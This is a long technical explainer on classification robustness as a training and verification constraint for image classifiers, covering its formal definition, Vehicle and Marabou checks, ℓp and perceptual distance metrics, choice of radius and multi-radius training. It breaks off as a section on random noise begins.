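# Classification robustness as a training constraint for image classifiers

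## What classification robustness requires

Classification robustness (CR) is a requirement on neural networks that sort images into classes. A network meets it at a training image if it gives the correct label to that image and every image within a small fixed distance of it. Engineers use CR as a constraint during training to push a network towards meeting it, and check afterwards whether it does.

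An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, so a classifier for it turns 784 numbers into ten. Training starts from images that people have labelled. A loss function measures how far the network's scores are from those labels, and the training program adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the loss. Engineers then usually judge the network by its accuracy on images kept out of training.

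A network can do well on that test and still fail on images that look identical to the ones it gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r. They kept all pixel values between 0 and 1 and used an approximate optimisation method, because finding the exact minimum is hard. For every network and every image they studied, they found a change that people can hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. A classifier still got about half of the MNIST digits right when noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them almost unreadable, but adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Other networks,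 including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

The result surprised people because it contradicted an assumption about images. As Szegedy and colleagues put it, tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class", so a good classifier should not change its prediction either. CR formalizes this expectation but omits "normally", which causes problems for images close to the border between two classes.

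### The definition, symbol by symbol

The name and the formula come from Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. They asked which logical property each common training method aims at, and identified CR as the goal of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images with their labels unchanged. (They also define standard, Lipschitz and strong classification robustness, which constrain the scores themselves.) Their definition of CR is:

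CR(ε, x̂): for all x, |x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ arg max N(x) = y

Here x̂ is a training image and y is its label in the dataset. N is the network, and N(x) is its list of scores for an input x. The operator arg max returns the class with the highest score, so "arg max N(x) = y" means that the network predicts y for x. The expression |x − x̂| is the distance between the two images under a chosen metric, and the radius ε is the largest distance that the requirement covers. All inputs within that distance form the ε-ball around x̂. The arrow means "implies", so CR does not constrain inputs outside the ball. The ball contains x̂ itself, so CR also requires the network to classify the training image correctly.

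The statement is strong mainly because it must hold "for all x". The table shows a hard-to-read digit labelled 7 and three perturbed copies, all within ε of it. The original and copies A and C follow an example by Casadio and colleagues, and copy B adds an ordinary case. For simplicity, the whole score is split between 7 and 9.

| Image | Score for 7 | Score for 9 | Prediction | Equal to the label? |
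|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.49 | 7 | yes |
| Copy A | 0.91 | 0.09 | 7 | yes |
| Copy B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 7 | yes |
| Copy C | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9 | no |

Copy C alone makes CR false for this image, even though 9 wins by only 0.02. The jump in copy A from 0.51 to 0.91 doesn't affect the result, because CR depends only on which class wins.

Deleting copy C from the table would not make CR true, because the image would still be in the ball. A single counterexample refutes CR, but proving it by testing would require checking every image in the ball, which is impossible in practice. If each pixel of an MNIST image may move by up to 0.1, and pixels take only the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, the ball still holds more than 10^1,000 images. Proof therefore requires a verifier, a program that reasons about the whole region at once.

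### Ties, valid pixels and the scope of the verdict

Before a program can check classification robustness, an engineer has to settle some details that the formula leaves out. Vehicle, a language for specifying what a neural network should do, makes these details explicit. According to *Vehicle* (2024), the user declares a network by giving only the types of its input and output, and marks each constraint the network should satisfy with the keyword `@property`. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) describe in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* how Vehicle translates such a specification into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for four theorem provers, which are programs for building machine-checked proofs.

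Vehicle's tutorial chapter *Proving Neural Network Robustness* defines classification robustness for MNIST. The code below follows that definition, with shorter names and no type declarations. The `!` operator picks an element from a list, so `classifier img ! k` is the score of class `k` for the image `img`. `boundedByEpsilon p` holds when the perturbation `p` changes no pixel by more than ε.

```
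advises img k = forall j . j != k =>
    classifier img ! k > classifier img ! j

validImage img = forall row col . 0 <= img ! row ! col <= 1

robustAround img k = forall p .
    boundedByEpsilon p and validImage (img - p) => advises (img - p) k

robust = foreach i . robustAround (images ! i) (labels ! i)
```

When two classes tie for the highest score, arg max has no single value. The definition of `advises` uses a strict ">", so a tie counts as a failure. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also requires a class's score to exceed every other score for an input to belong to its region, so a tied input belongs to no region. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, encodes CR with "≤", which lets a tie pass. The choice will rarely matter on ordinary images, but a network that gives every class the same score for every input satisfies the "≤"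 version for any image and any label. The strict version is therefore safer as a training constraint.

**Valid pixels.** In the formula, x ranges over all lists of real numbers. With ε = 0.1, the ball around an image with a black pixel includes inputs whose value at that pixel is −0.1, which no image has. Vehicle's `validImage` condition, to the left of the arrow, excludes these inputs, as the limits in the 2013 search did. This weakens the requirement, so a network that fails without the condition can pass with it. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the general form, in which the engineer may supply any condition that defines which inputs are admissible.

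Image files with 256 levels have a step of 1/255, or about 0.0039, between neighbouring values. The tutorial's sample run uses ε = 0.005, which lets each pixel of a stored image change by one level. Vehicle declares pixels as real numbers, so the verifier also checks values between those levels. A proof therefore covers more images than the engineer needs, and a counterexample may be an image that no such file can store exactly.

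The definition covers a single training image. To extend it to a dataset, the last line of the specification uses `foreach`, which returns a separate true or false for each image. `forall` would instead return one truth value for the whole dataset, which would be false whether one image failed or all 60,000 in the MNIST training set did. According to Vehicle's tutorial, that single statement is unlikely to be true. In the tutorial's sample run, the verifier checks two images and reports success on both after nine queries each, which matches the number of wrong digits that could score higher than the right one.

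### Robust, astute and correct

People often use "robust" for two different properties. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier robust at x̂ if its prediction stays the same throughout the ball, and astute at x̂ if its prediction equals the given label y throughout the ball. CR is astuteness, which holds exactly when the classifier is robust at x̂ and classifies x̂ correctly.

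A network that labels a certain 7 as a 1, and continues to do so under every perturbation within ε, is robust at that image even though it is wrong. A network that predicts 1 for every input is robust everywhere, at any radius, but is right on only a tenth of a test set with ten equally common digits. Robustness in this sense therefore cannot serve as a training target by itself.

The same caution applies to certificates, which are computed guarantees that no perturbation below a given size changes a prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong about nearby images. For this reason the usual measure is robust accuracy, which they define as the probability that the model classifies an image correctly and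 is also robust at that image. Yang and colleagues call the same quantity astuteness over a data distribution.

Casadio and colleagues argue against building the label into the constraint, because such a constraint penalises a network that is perfectly stable around an image but misclassifies it, and so combines the goals of accuracy and robustness. They would rather compare each perturbed output with the network's own output for x̂. Their objection has some force when an engineer adds the constraint to an ordinary loss and wants to control the two goals separately. CR is still a reasonable property to want, since a user needs the network's answer to be correct as well as stable. In Vehicle, an engineer who wants to check stability alone can run the network on the images first and supply its predictions in place of the labels.

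Robustness and astuteness both hold the label fixed across the ball. A third requirement is that the network give each perturbed image its own correct label, even if that differs from the original image's label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) compare the three in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Let h be the classifier, c the function that returns the correct label, x the original input and x′ a perturbed one. Robustness compares h(x′) with h(x), astuteness compares it with c(x), and the third requirement compares it with c(x′). The three comparisons agree if the classifier is right on the original inputs and no perturbation within the radius changes the correct label. Otherwise, their results can differ greatly.

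A classifier's predictions can be hard to change even when errors lie a few changes away from almost every input. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are random strings of bits, and the correct label is 1 when four particular bits are all 1. A learning algorithm has produced an over-strict rule that predicts 1 only when 100 particular bits, including those four, are all 1. By the paper's formulas, an adversary has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the rule's prediction, but at most five on average to reach an input that the rule gets wrong. This is because turning on the four bits that matter changes the correct label to 1 while the rule still predicts 0.

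The opposite mismatch also occurs, and it counts against CR. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, show that a classifier with no errors can violate the fixed-label requirement. In their example, the correct label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes it. A perfect classifier's output changes too, so it fails the fixed-label requirement at every input once the ball allows a single flip. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers a ball that covers the whole input space. The best classifier under the fixed-label requirement is then a constant, while only the exact target function meets the own-label requirement.

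In principle, then, the own-label requirement is better, and both Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer it for theoretical work. But checking it requires the correct label of every point in the ball, and nobody has labelled those points. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the fixed-label version, noting that the alternative is usually impossible to measure. CR needs only the label already in the dataset, but it assumes that this label is correct for the whole ball.

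| The prediction for every x in the ball must equal | Names in use | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| the prediction for x̂ | robust (Yang and colleagues); arbitrary CR (Wurm) | the network |
| the given label y of x̂ | CR (Casadio and colleagues); astute (Yang and colleagues); constant in the ball (Gourdeau and colleagues) | the network and one label |
| the correct label of x itself | exact in the ball (Gourdeau and colleagues) | the network and the correct label of every point in the ball |

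### Why CR cannot hold at every input

Casadio and colleagues state classification robustness for training images. The same guarantee is almost never possible around every possible input if the network ever predicts more than one class, even if its predictions only have to be stable. One might want that broader guarantee because a network in use will receive images that were not in its training set.

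A network that gives different predictions for two inputs cannot be robust at every input, however small the radius ε. The straight line between the two inputs can be divided by points that each lie within ε of the next, with a smaller ε requiring more points. Because the predictions differ at the two ends, some pair of neighbouring points must also have different predictions. Each point in that pair lies in the ball around the other, so the network is not robust at either. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for any classifier with real-valued inputs and at least two classes. Their smallest example has one input feature and five training points, and the learned classifier switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so the classifier is robust at all five training points for any radius below about 0.0054, but it is not robust at the switching point for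 any radius.

They overstate the result when they conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile and that competition results declaring networks robust are necessarily incorrect. A proof that a network is robust at 500 listed images remains true of those images even if the network fails at other points. The theorem does show, however, that such a proof is not a guarantee for all inputs.

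There are three ways around the theorem, each with a drawback. The first is to allow ties. Wurm constructs a function of one variable whose two class scores are equal from −1/2 to 1/2, so either class may count as the prediction there. No ball of radius 1/2 then contains both a point where one class scores strictly higher and a point where the other does. (Wurm gives the radius as 1, but under the paper's definition the tied interval must be 2ε wide.) Wurm notes that ordinary training does not produce such functions. The second is to let the network abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output class meaning "no guaranteed answer", which the network returns in a band along the decision boundary (the inputs where the predicted class changes). Two inputs within ε of each other then never receive different ordinary labels, but inputs in the band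 receive no ordinary label. The third is to use discrete inputs, since the theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously. If pixels take only 256 levels and ε is smaller than one step, each ball contains a single image, so stability holds trivially everywhere.

Requiring CR only around the training images avoids the contradiction as long as balls with different labels do not overlap. Leino and colleagues prove that if a network is robust at two points and classifies them differently, the points must lie more than 2ε apart. Whether a dataset meets that condition depends on the size of ε and the distance metric, and the definition fixes neither. Casadio and colleagues list three choices an engineer must make before training with CR: the radius ε, the distance metric, and the method for sampling perturbed images from the ball, since training cannot cover them all.

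## Choosing the distance metric and the radius

The radius ε is a distance, so its meaning depends on the metric. For grayscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of radius 1 can turn only a single black pixel white under the ℓ2 metric, but it can turn the image into any other image under the ℓ∞ metric.

### What the common metrics permit

Write δ for the perturbation x − x̂, a list with one entry for each pixel value. Most research on image classifiers measures the length of δ with one of three norms:

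- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

The ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel change at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls limit the combined size of the changes, so a perturbation can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. For the same radius, a perturbation spread evenly over many pixels must change each one less under ℓ1 than under ℓ2, so ℓ1 mostly describes changes to a handful of pixels. Some researchers also use ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels and ignores the size of each change.

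For any perturbation, the ℓ∞ length is at most the ℓ2 length, which is at most the ℓ1 length. So at the same ε, the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball. A network that satisfies CR under ℓ∞ therefore also satisfies it under ℓ2 and ℓ1 at that ε, but satisfying it under ℓ2 or ℓ1 doesn't guarantee it under ℓ∞.

One example is a linear classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B. Its margin, the score for A minus the score for B, is 3x₁ − 4x₂, and it predicts A when the margin is positive. At the point (1, 0.5), which is labeled A, the margin is 3 − 2 = 1. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the margin by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, and CR fails once some perturbation in the ball reduces the margin to zero.

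Under ℓ∞, both inputs can change by the full ε. The worst perturbation lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which reduces the margin by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. Under ℓ1, the absolute changes to the two inputs can add up to at most ε. The worst perturbation changes only x₂, whose weight is larger in magnitude, and reduces the margin by 4ε. Under ℓ2, the worst perturbation points directly opposite to the weight vector (3, −4), which has length 5, so the margin falls by 5ε.

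| Metric | Worst perturbation | Fall in the margin | Robust radius | Worst margin at ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−ε, ε) | 7ε | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | −0.05 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.6ε, 0.8ε) | 5ε | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.25 |
| ℓ1 | (0, ε) | 4ε | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

For the same classifier and point, the constraint at ε = 0.15 fails under ℓ∞ but holds under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

The numbers 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule, known as the dual-norm rule, for any list of weights g:

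max of g · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε = ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here g · δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, and 1/∞ counts as 0. For ℓ∞, no product gᵢδᵢ can exceed |gᵢ|ε, and all of them equal that value when every δᵢ has size ε and the sign of gᵢ, so the maximum is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. For ℓ1, the sum cannot exceed ε times the largest |gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δ changes only that input, by ε and with the sign of gᵢ. For ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum by ε times the ℓ2 norm of g, and a δ of length ε in the direction of g attains the bound. The robust radius of a linear classifier is therefore its margin divided by the dual norm of its weights.

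Over a small enough ball, the margin of a deep, nonlinear network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient, so the rule still indicates which perturbations will do the most harm.

### How the balls compare on a real image

The gap between the metrics widens as the number of inputs grows. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier for these images has weights of size 0.01 on every input and a margin of 1. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths of the weights are then 30.72, about 0.554 and 0.01, so the robust radius is about 0.033 under ℓ∞, 1.8 under ℓ2 and 100 under ℓ1.

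Researchers therefore use very different radii for different metrics. For CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses reference radii of 8/255 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1.

| Metric and radius | Largest possible change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly over all 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | about 128/255 | about 2.3/255 |
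| ℓ1, 12 | 255/255, on up to 12 values | about 1/255 |

None of these balls contains another. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, three and a half times the usual ℓ2 radius. Its ℓ1 length is about 96, eight times the usual ℓ1 radius. The ℓ2 ball, however, lets one value change by half the brightness range, 16 times what the ℓ∞ ball allows. A result at the usual radius under one metric therefore implies very little about robustness under the others.

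### Changes that pixel distances miss

Unlike people, all three metrics compare images pixel by pixel. If a white vertical stroke 20 pixels high on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, 20 white pixels turn black and 20 black pixels turn white. The result looks the same, but its distance from the original is 1 under ℓ∞, about 6.3 under ℓ2 and 40 under ℓ1. Erasing a bar of 15 white pixels from the top of a 7 leaves something close to a 1, at a distance of only about 3.9 under ℓ2 and 15 under ℓ1.

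A larger radius does not solve the problem, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every valid image, and an ℓ2 ball large enough to include the image with the moved stroke would also include the 7 without its bar.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) argues that two images that are close enough under one of these norms look alike, but that images that look alike, such as slightly rotated copies, may not be close. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) denies that closeness implies visual similarity or the reverse, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that images from different categories can be very close. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "close enough". Changing each pixel by one brightness level will hardly ever alter what people see, but changing each by 0.3 of the full brightness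 range can.

For shifts and rotations, an engineer can bound the transformation directly instead of using a pixel ball. The 2017 paper describes each perturbed image by a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle, and searches for a combination that changes the prediction. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) describes an ideal metric that would stay near zero as a digit moves. Its plots for translations of an MNIST digit show that neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ does this.

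### Perceptual distances

Another option is to measure similarity with a neural network. The most common such metric is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It passes both images through a convolutional network, scales the internal activations at each position to length 1, and measures how far apart the two sets of activations are. Its designers fitted the weights in this comparison to human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines adversarial examples using an ε-ball under LPIPS. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), this approach is attractive because training within such a ball could also protect a network against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

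LPIPS is itself a network and has adversarial examples of its own. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports a search for perturbations of at most 0.05 per pixel that maximize the LPIPS distance. For nearly all the validation images of ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of photographs, the search pushed the distance above 0.5, a level supposed to mark visible differences. An LPIPS ball can therefore leave out images that look identical to the original.

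It can also let in images that look different. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes attacks that moved each of 30 photographs far towards another picture while keeping it at the same LPIPS distance from the original as a slightly noisy copy. Both papers propose more robust versions of the metric. Until such a version withstands determined attacks, CR under a perceptual metric depends on the robustness of two networks, the classifier and the metric.

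### Boxes, and what verifiers can handle

An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, which sets the same limits on every input. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, replace it with a hyper-rectangle, or box, which has a separate lower limit lᵢ and upper limit uᵢ for each input:

H(l, u) = all x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i

The ℓ∞ ball is a box with lower bounds lᵢ = x̂ᵢ − ε and upper bounds uᵢ = x̂ᵢ + ε. Restricting the ball to the valid range from 0 to 1 also gives a box. For images, a box could allow larger changes to the background than to the object, or set a separate limit for each colour channel.

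Boxes are more useful where inputs have different units. Flinkow and colleagues give the example of a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, whose inputs include a distance in feet and speeds in feet per second, so a single ε for all of them would make no sense. However, each bound of a box must be a constant, so a box cannot express a condition that relates one input to another, such as "the drone is above the line y = −x". The convex hull of the relevant points would fit more closely but would take much more computation.

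The metric also determines which tools can check the result. The verifier Marabou works with linear arithmetic, so it can handle an ℓ∞ ball or a box directly, as a list of linear inequalities with two for each input. It can also handle an ℓ1 ball in principle, with one extra variable per input for the size of the change. The ℓ2 ball involves squares, and Vehicle's tutorial says that specifications with Euclidean distance may not be feasible for Marabou. It also says that Marabou accepts only one occurrence of a neural network per specification, which rules out a perceptual metric because that would require a second network.

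Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, is the usual way to get a guarantee for ℓ2. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, notes that the method scales to networks of any size. However, the guarantee is statistical and applies to the voting procedure rather than the original network.

Engineers who plan to prove classification robustness with a verifier usually choose ℓ∞ or a box, but the proof then doesn't cover shifts or rotations.

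### Networks tested under several metrics

Training under one metric protects a network unevenly under the others. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust networks on 1,000 images per network and metric. Twenty of the networks were for CIFAR-10 and ten were for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives the robust accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 networks at the reference radii under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

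| Metric used in training | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (Gowal) | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| ℓ∞ (Engstrom) | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| ℓ2 (Engstrom) | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |
| ℓ1 (Jiang) | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (Maini) | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The two Engstrom networks make the fairest comparison because they come from the same software library. Training under ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ gained 21.5 points under ℓ1 and 11 under ℓ2, but lost 21.4 under ℓ∞. The other networks also differ in design and training data, so their results are weaker evidence about the metric. Both ℓ∞-trained networks do very badly under ℓ1. A possible reason, based on the size table above, is that the ℓ1 ball allows a dozen values to change across the full brightness range, while these networks were trained only on changes of at most 8/255.

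Talluri reports a smaller gap. Ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks lost 12.3 points on average when the test covered several metrics, and 23.5 points under the worst metric. The ℓ1 radii in that test went up to 10, compared with 12 in Scionis and colleagues' test, which may explain part of the difference.

An engineer can train a network on several kinds of perturbation, but it is hard to make the network withstand all of them. The usual measure is union accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every metric in the test. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy can never exceed the network's lowest accuracy under any single metric.

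Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, compared three methods at the same three radii on CIFAR-100, which has images like those of CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. One established method, MSD, trains a single network on the strongest perturbation found under any of the metrics. It reached a union accuracy of 15.21%. Another, ERMC, reached 15.86%. Zhang and Wang's method gives some layers several versions, suited to different metrics, and a small routing component picks one version for each image. This method reached 18.23%, with 28.40% under ℓ1, 36.48% under ℓ2 and 19.71% under ℓ∞.

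The 18.23% union accuracy may be an overestimate. When Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that also steered images to the version specialised for ℓ1, accuracy was 14.58%, compared with 19.71% under the standard ℓ∞ attack. Union accuracy also depends heavily on the radii. Almost every image that survived the standard ℓ∞ attack also survived the other two, so a smaller ℓ∞ radius would have raised union accuracy more than any gain under ℓ1 or ℓ2.

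### Customary radii and where they came from

After choosing a metric, most researchers take the radius from earlier papers. For MNIST under ℓ∞ the usual value is 0.3, which Flinkow and colleagues also use. For CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, or about 0.031, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the most common case. For ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues use 4/255 under ℓ∞, 3.0 under ℓ2 and 40 under ℓ1. Researchers agree less on the radius outside ℓ∞. On ImageNet-100, Zhang and Wang also use 4/255 under ℓ∞, but 2.0 under ℓ2 and 75 under ℓ1.

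The early papers give these numbers little support. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Szegedy and colleagues measured perturbations with ℓ2 but never derived a radius, and instead judged whether the average change per pixel was small enough. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved to ℓ∞, arguing that a pixel change of less than 1/255 is finer than an ordinary image file can record, so it should not alter the correct label. That argument justifies a radius of about 1/255, but the customary radius is eight times as large for CIFAR-10 and more than 76 times as large for MNIST. Talluri traces the 8/255 standard to later work by Madry and colleagues on adversarial training.

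Resolution explains why ImageNet has a smaller ℓ∞ radius than CIFAR-10 but a larger ℓ2 radius. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 3.0, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2/255, close to the 2.3/255 that a radius of 0.5 allows on CIFAR-10. An engineer who resizes images should therefore rescale an ℓ2 radius in proportion to the square root of the number of values, but can leave an ℓ∞ radius unchanged.

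Using customary radii makes results comparable, but networks can rank differently at other radii. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the same networks at ten radii, under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against the radius and comparing whole curves. For someone choosing between two networks, the useful part of the curve covers the perturbation sizes expected in use.

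### Grounds for choosing a radius

The most direct way to choose a radius is to estimate how much the images will be disturbed in use. If a camera adds noise, an engineer can photograph the same scene repeatedly and measure how much the pictures differ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, on each value of a CIFAR-sized image, its ℓ2 length is about 0.55, and the largest change to any one value is usually near 0.04. Both are slightly above the usual radii.

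Requiring CR throughout a ball that covers the noise is stricter than requiring resistance to noise, because CR must hold at the worst point in the ball, which random noise will hardly ever hit. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, treat worst-case robustness and robustness to random noise as separate properties and report that training for one brings only limited improvement in the other. If noise is the only concern, CR at a radius that covers it may be stricter than necessary.

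**Visibility.** Many papers justify a radius by saying that people cannot see the perturbation. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each participant saw 50 images of birds, 224 by 224 pixels, and said whether each had been altered. The images were ten photographs in five versions each: the original and adversarial copies with ℓ∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The copies came from attacks on one of two standard networks. Before starting, participants saw one original beside an altered copy at 8/255 and another original beside an altered copy at 1/255.

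Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They recognised a majority of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Four in five of the images were altered, but the low detection rates for small perturbations show that participants did not simply answer "altered" every time. They knew what to look for and saw several versions of the same bird, so people who are not looking for changes would probably notice less. CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller than these photographs. Even so, the result is evidence against calling 8/255 imperceptible in general.

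Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones when a human operator might spot the large ones. This is a sound reason to test at 1/255 and 2/255 as well. However, visibility is only a rough guide for CR, because the constraint requires the label to stay correct, and people can see noise on a photograph of a bird and still recognise the bird. Studies that ask people to relabel perturbed images test more directly whether the label is still correct.

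**Distance between classes.** Balls of radius ε around images with different labels must not overlap, so a single ε for the whole dataset can be at most half the smallest distance between classes. Siedel and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images as about 0.212, which limits ε to about 0.106, or 27/255.

This limit guarantees only that the constraint is consistent at the listed images. The label may still be wrong in parts of a ball. The limit also depends on a single pair of images, so one mislabeled duplicate would reduce it to zero. Some training methods avoid this by giving each image its own radius.

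For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, a radius based on pixel precision would be about 1/255, one based on convention would be 8/255, and one based on class separation could be anything up to 27/255. The best starting point is the disturbance expected in use, because only this criterion depends on how people will use the network. The distance between classes can then be used to check that the chosen radius is not impossibly large.

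### Training over a range of radii

Training at a large radius lowers the number of images on which the network satisfies CR at small radii, so a large radius is not a safe default for an engineer who is unsure which to choose. This happens even though a network that satisfies CR at 8/255 for some image also satisfies it at 1/255, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured this on CIFAR-10. They trained copies of one standard network, each at a single ℓ∞ radius, and tested every copy at five radii. The best result at each test radius nearly always came from the copy trained at that radius. They also trained a copy on randomly drawn radii and built a network, TCN, that takes the radius as an extra input. A small component converts the radius into adjustments to the network's internal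 activations and adds 4.6% to the parameter count. The table shows accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy in the column for radius 0.

| Training | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 | 65.64 |
| Fixed at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 |
| Random radii | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 | 71.23 |
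| TCN, always given 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |
| TCN, given the test radius | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |

Training with random radii gave 3.5 points higher clean accuracy than training at 8/255, but 3.9 points lower accuracy at the largest radius. Using random radii requires no change to the network and is a reasonable default when the right radius is uncertain.

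The last row overstates how well TCN would perform in deployment, where the size of the perturbation is unknown. Supplying a different radius in each column amounts to testing a different classifier each time. The row with the supplied radius held at 8/255 is the fair comparison, and there TCN still beats random radii by almost two points on average.

The advantage does not hold on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger TCN scored 21.82% at 8/255 even when given the test radius, while the same kind of network trained only at 8/255 scored 39.61%.

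### Checking the units

A radius has its intended effect only if the program applies it on the right scale. Many training programs standardise images before passing them to the network, by subtracting the average pixel value from each pixel and dividing the result by the standard deviation. For one colour channel of CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about 0.247, so a pixel change of 8/255, or 0.0314, becomes 0.0314 / 0.247 ≈ 0.127 in the standardised image.

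If an engineer applies ε = 8/255 after standardisation without converting it, the perturbation changes the standardised values by up to 0.0314. This corresponds to a change of up to 0.0314 × 0.247 ≈ 0.0078 in the original pixels, or about 2/255, which is a quarter of the intended radius.

The program will run normally, and the results will look excellent. In Hou and Liu's experiment, the network trained at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 43.10% at 8/255 and 75.82% at 2/255. An engineer who made this mistake when testing that network would overstate its robust accuracy by more than 32 percentage points.

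The simplest remedy is to make standardisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack, the verifier and the limits on valid pixels all use the scale from 0 to 1. The alternative is to divide ε by the standard deviation and convert the limits 0 and 1 to the standardised scale. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, an ℓ∞ ball becomes a box with a different width for each channel, and an ℓ2 ball becomes an ellipsoid, which code written for ordinary ℓ2 balls will not handle correctly.

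## Choosing how to sample the ball

Classification robustness covers every image in the ball, but a training program can compute the loss at only a few of them. If it passes over the dataset 100 times and uses one perturbed copy of each image per pass, it trains the network on 100 points from each ball. The result depends on which points the program picks. Casadio and colleagues list four ways to pick them: random sampling, adversarial attacks, generative algorithms and prior knowledge of the images. An engineer can also avoid sampling by computing bounds on the network's scores over the whole ball.

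### Random noise

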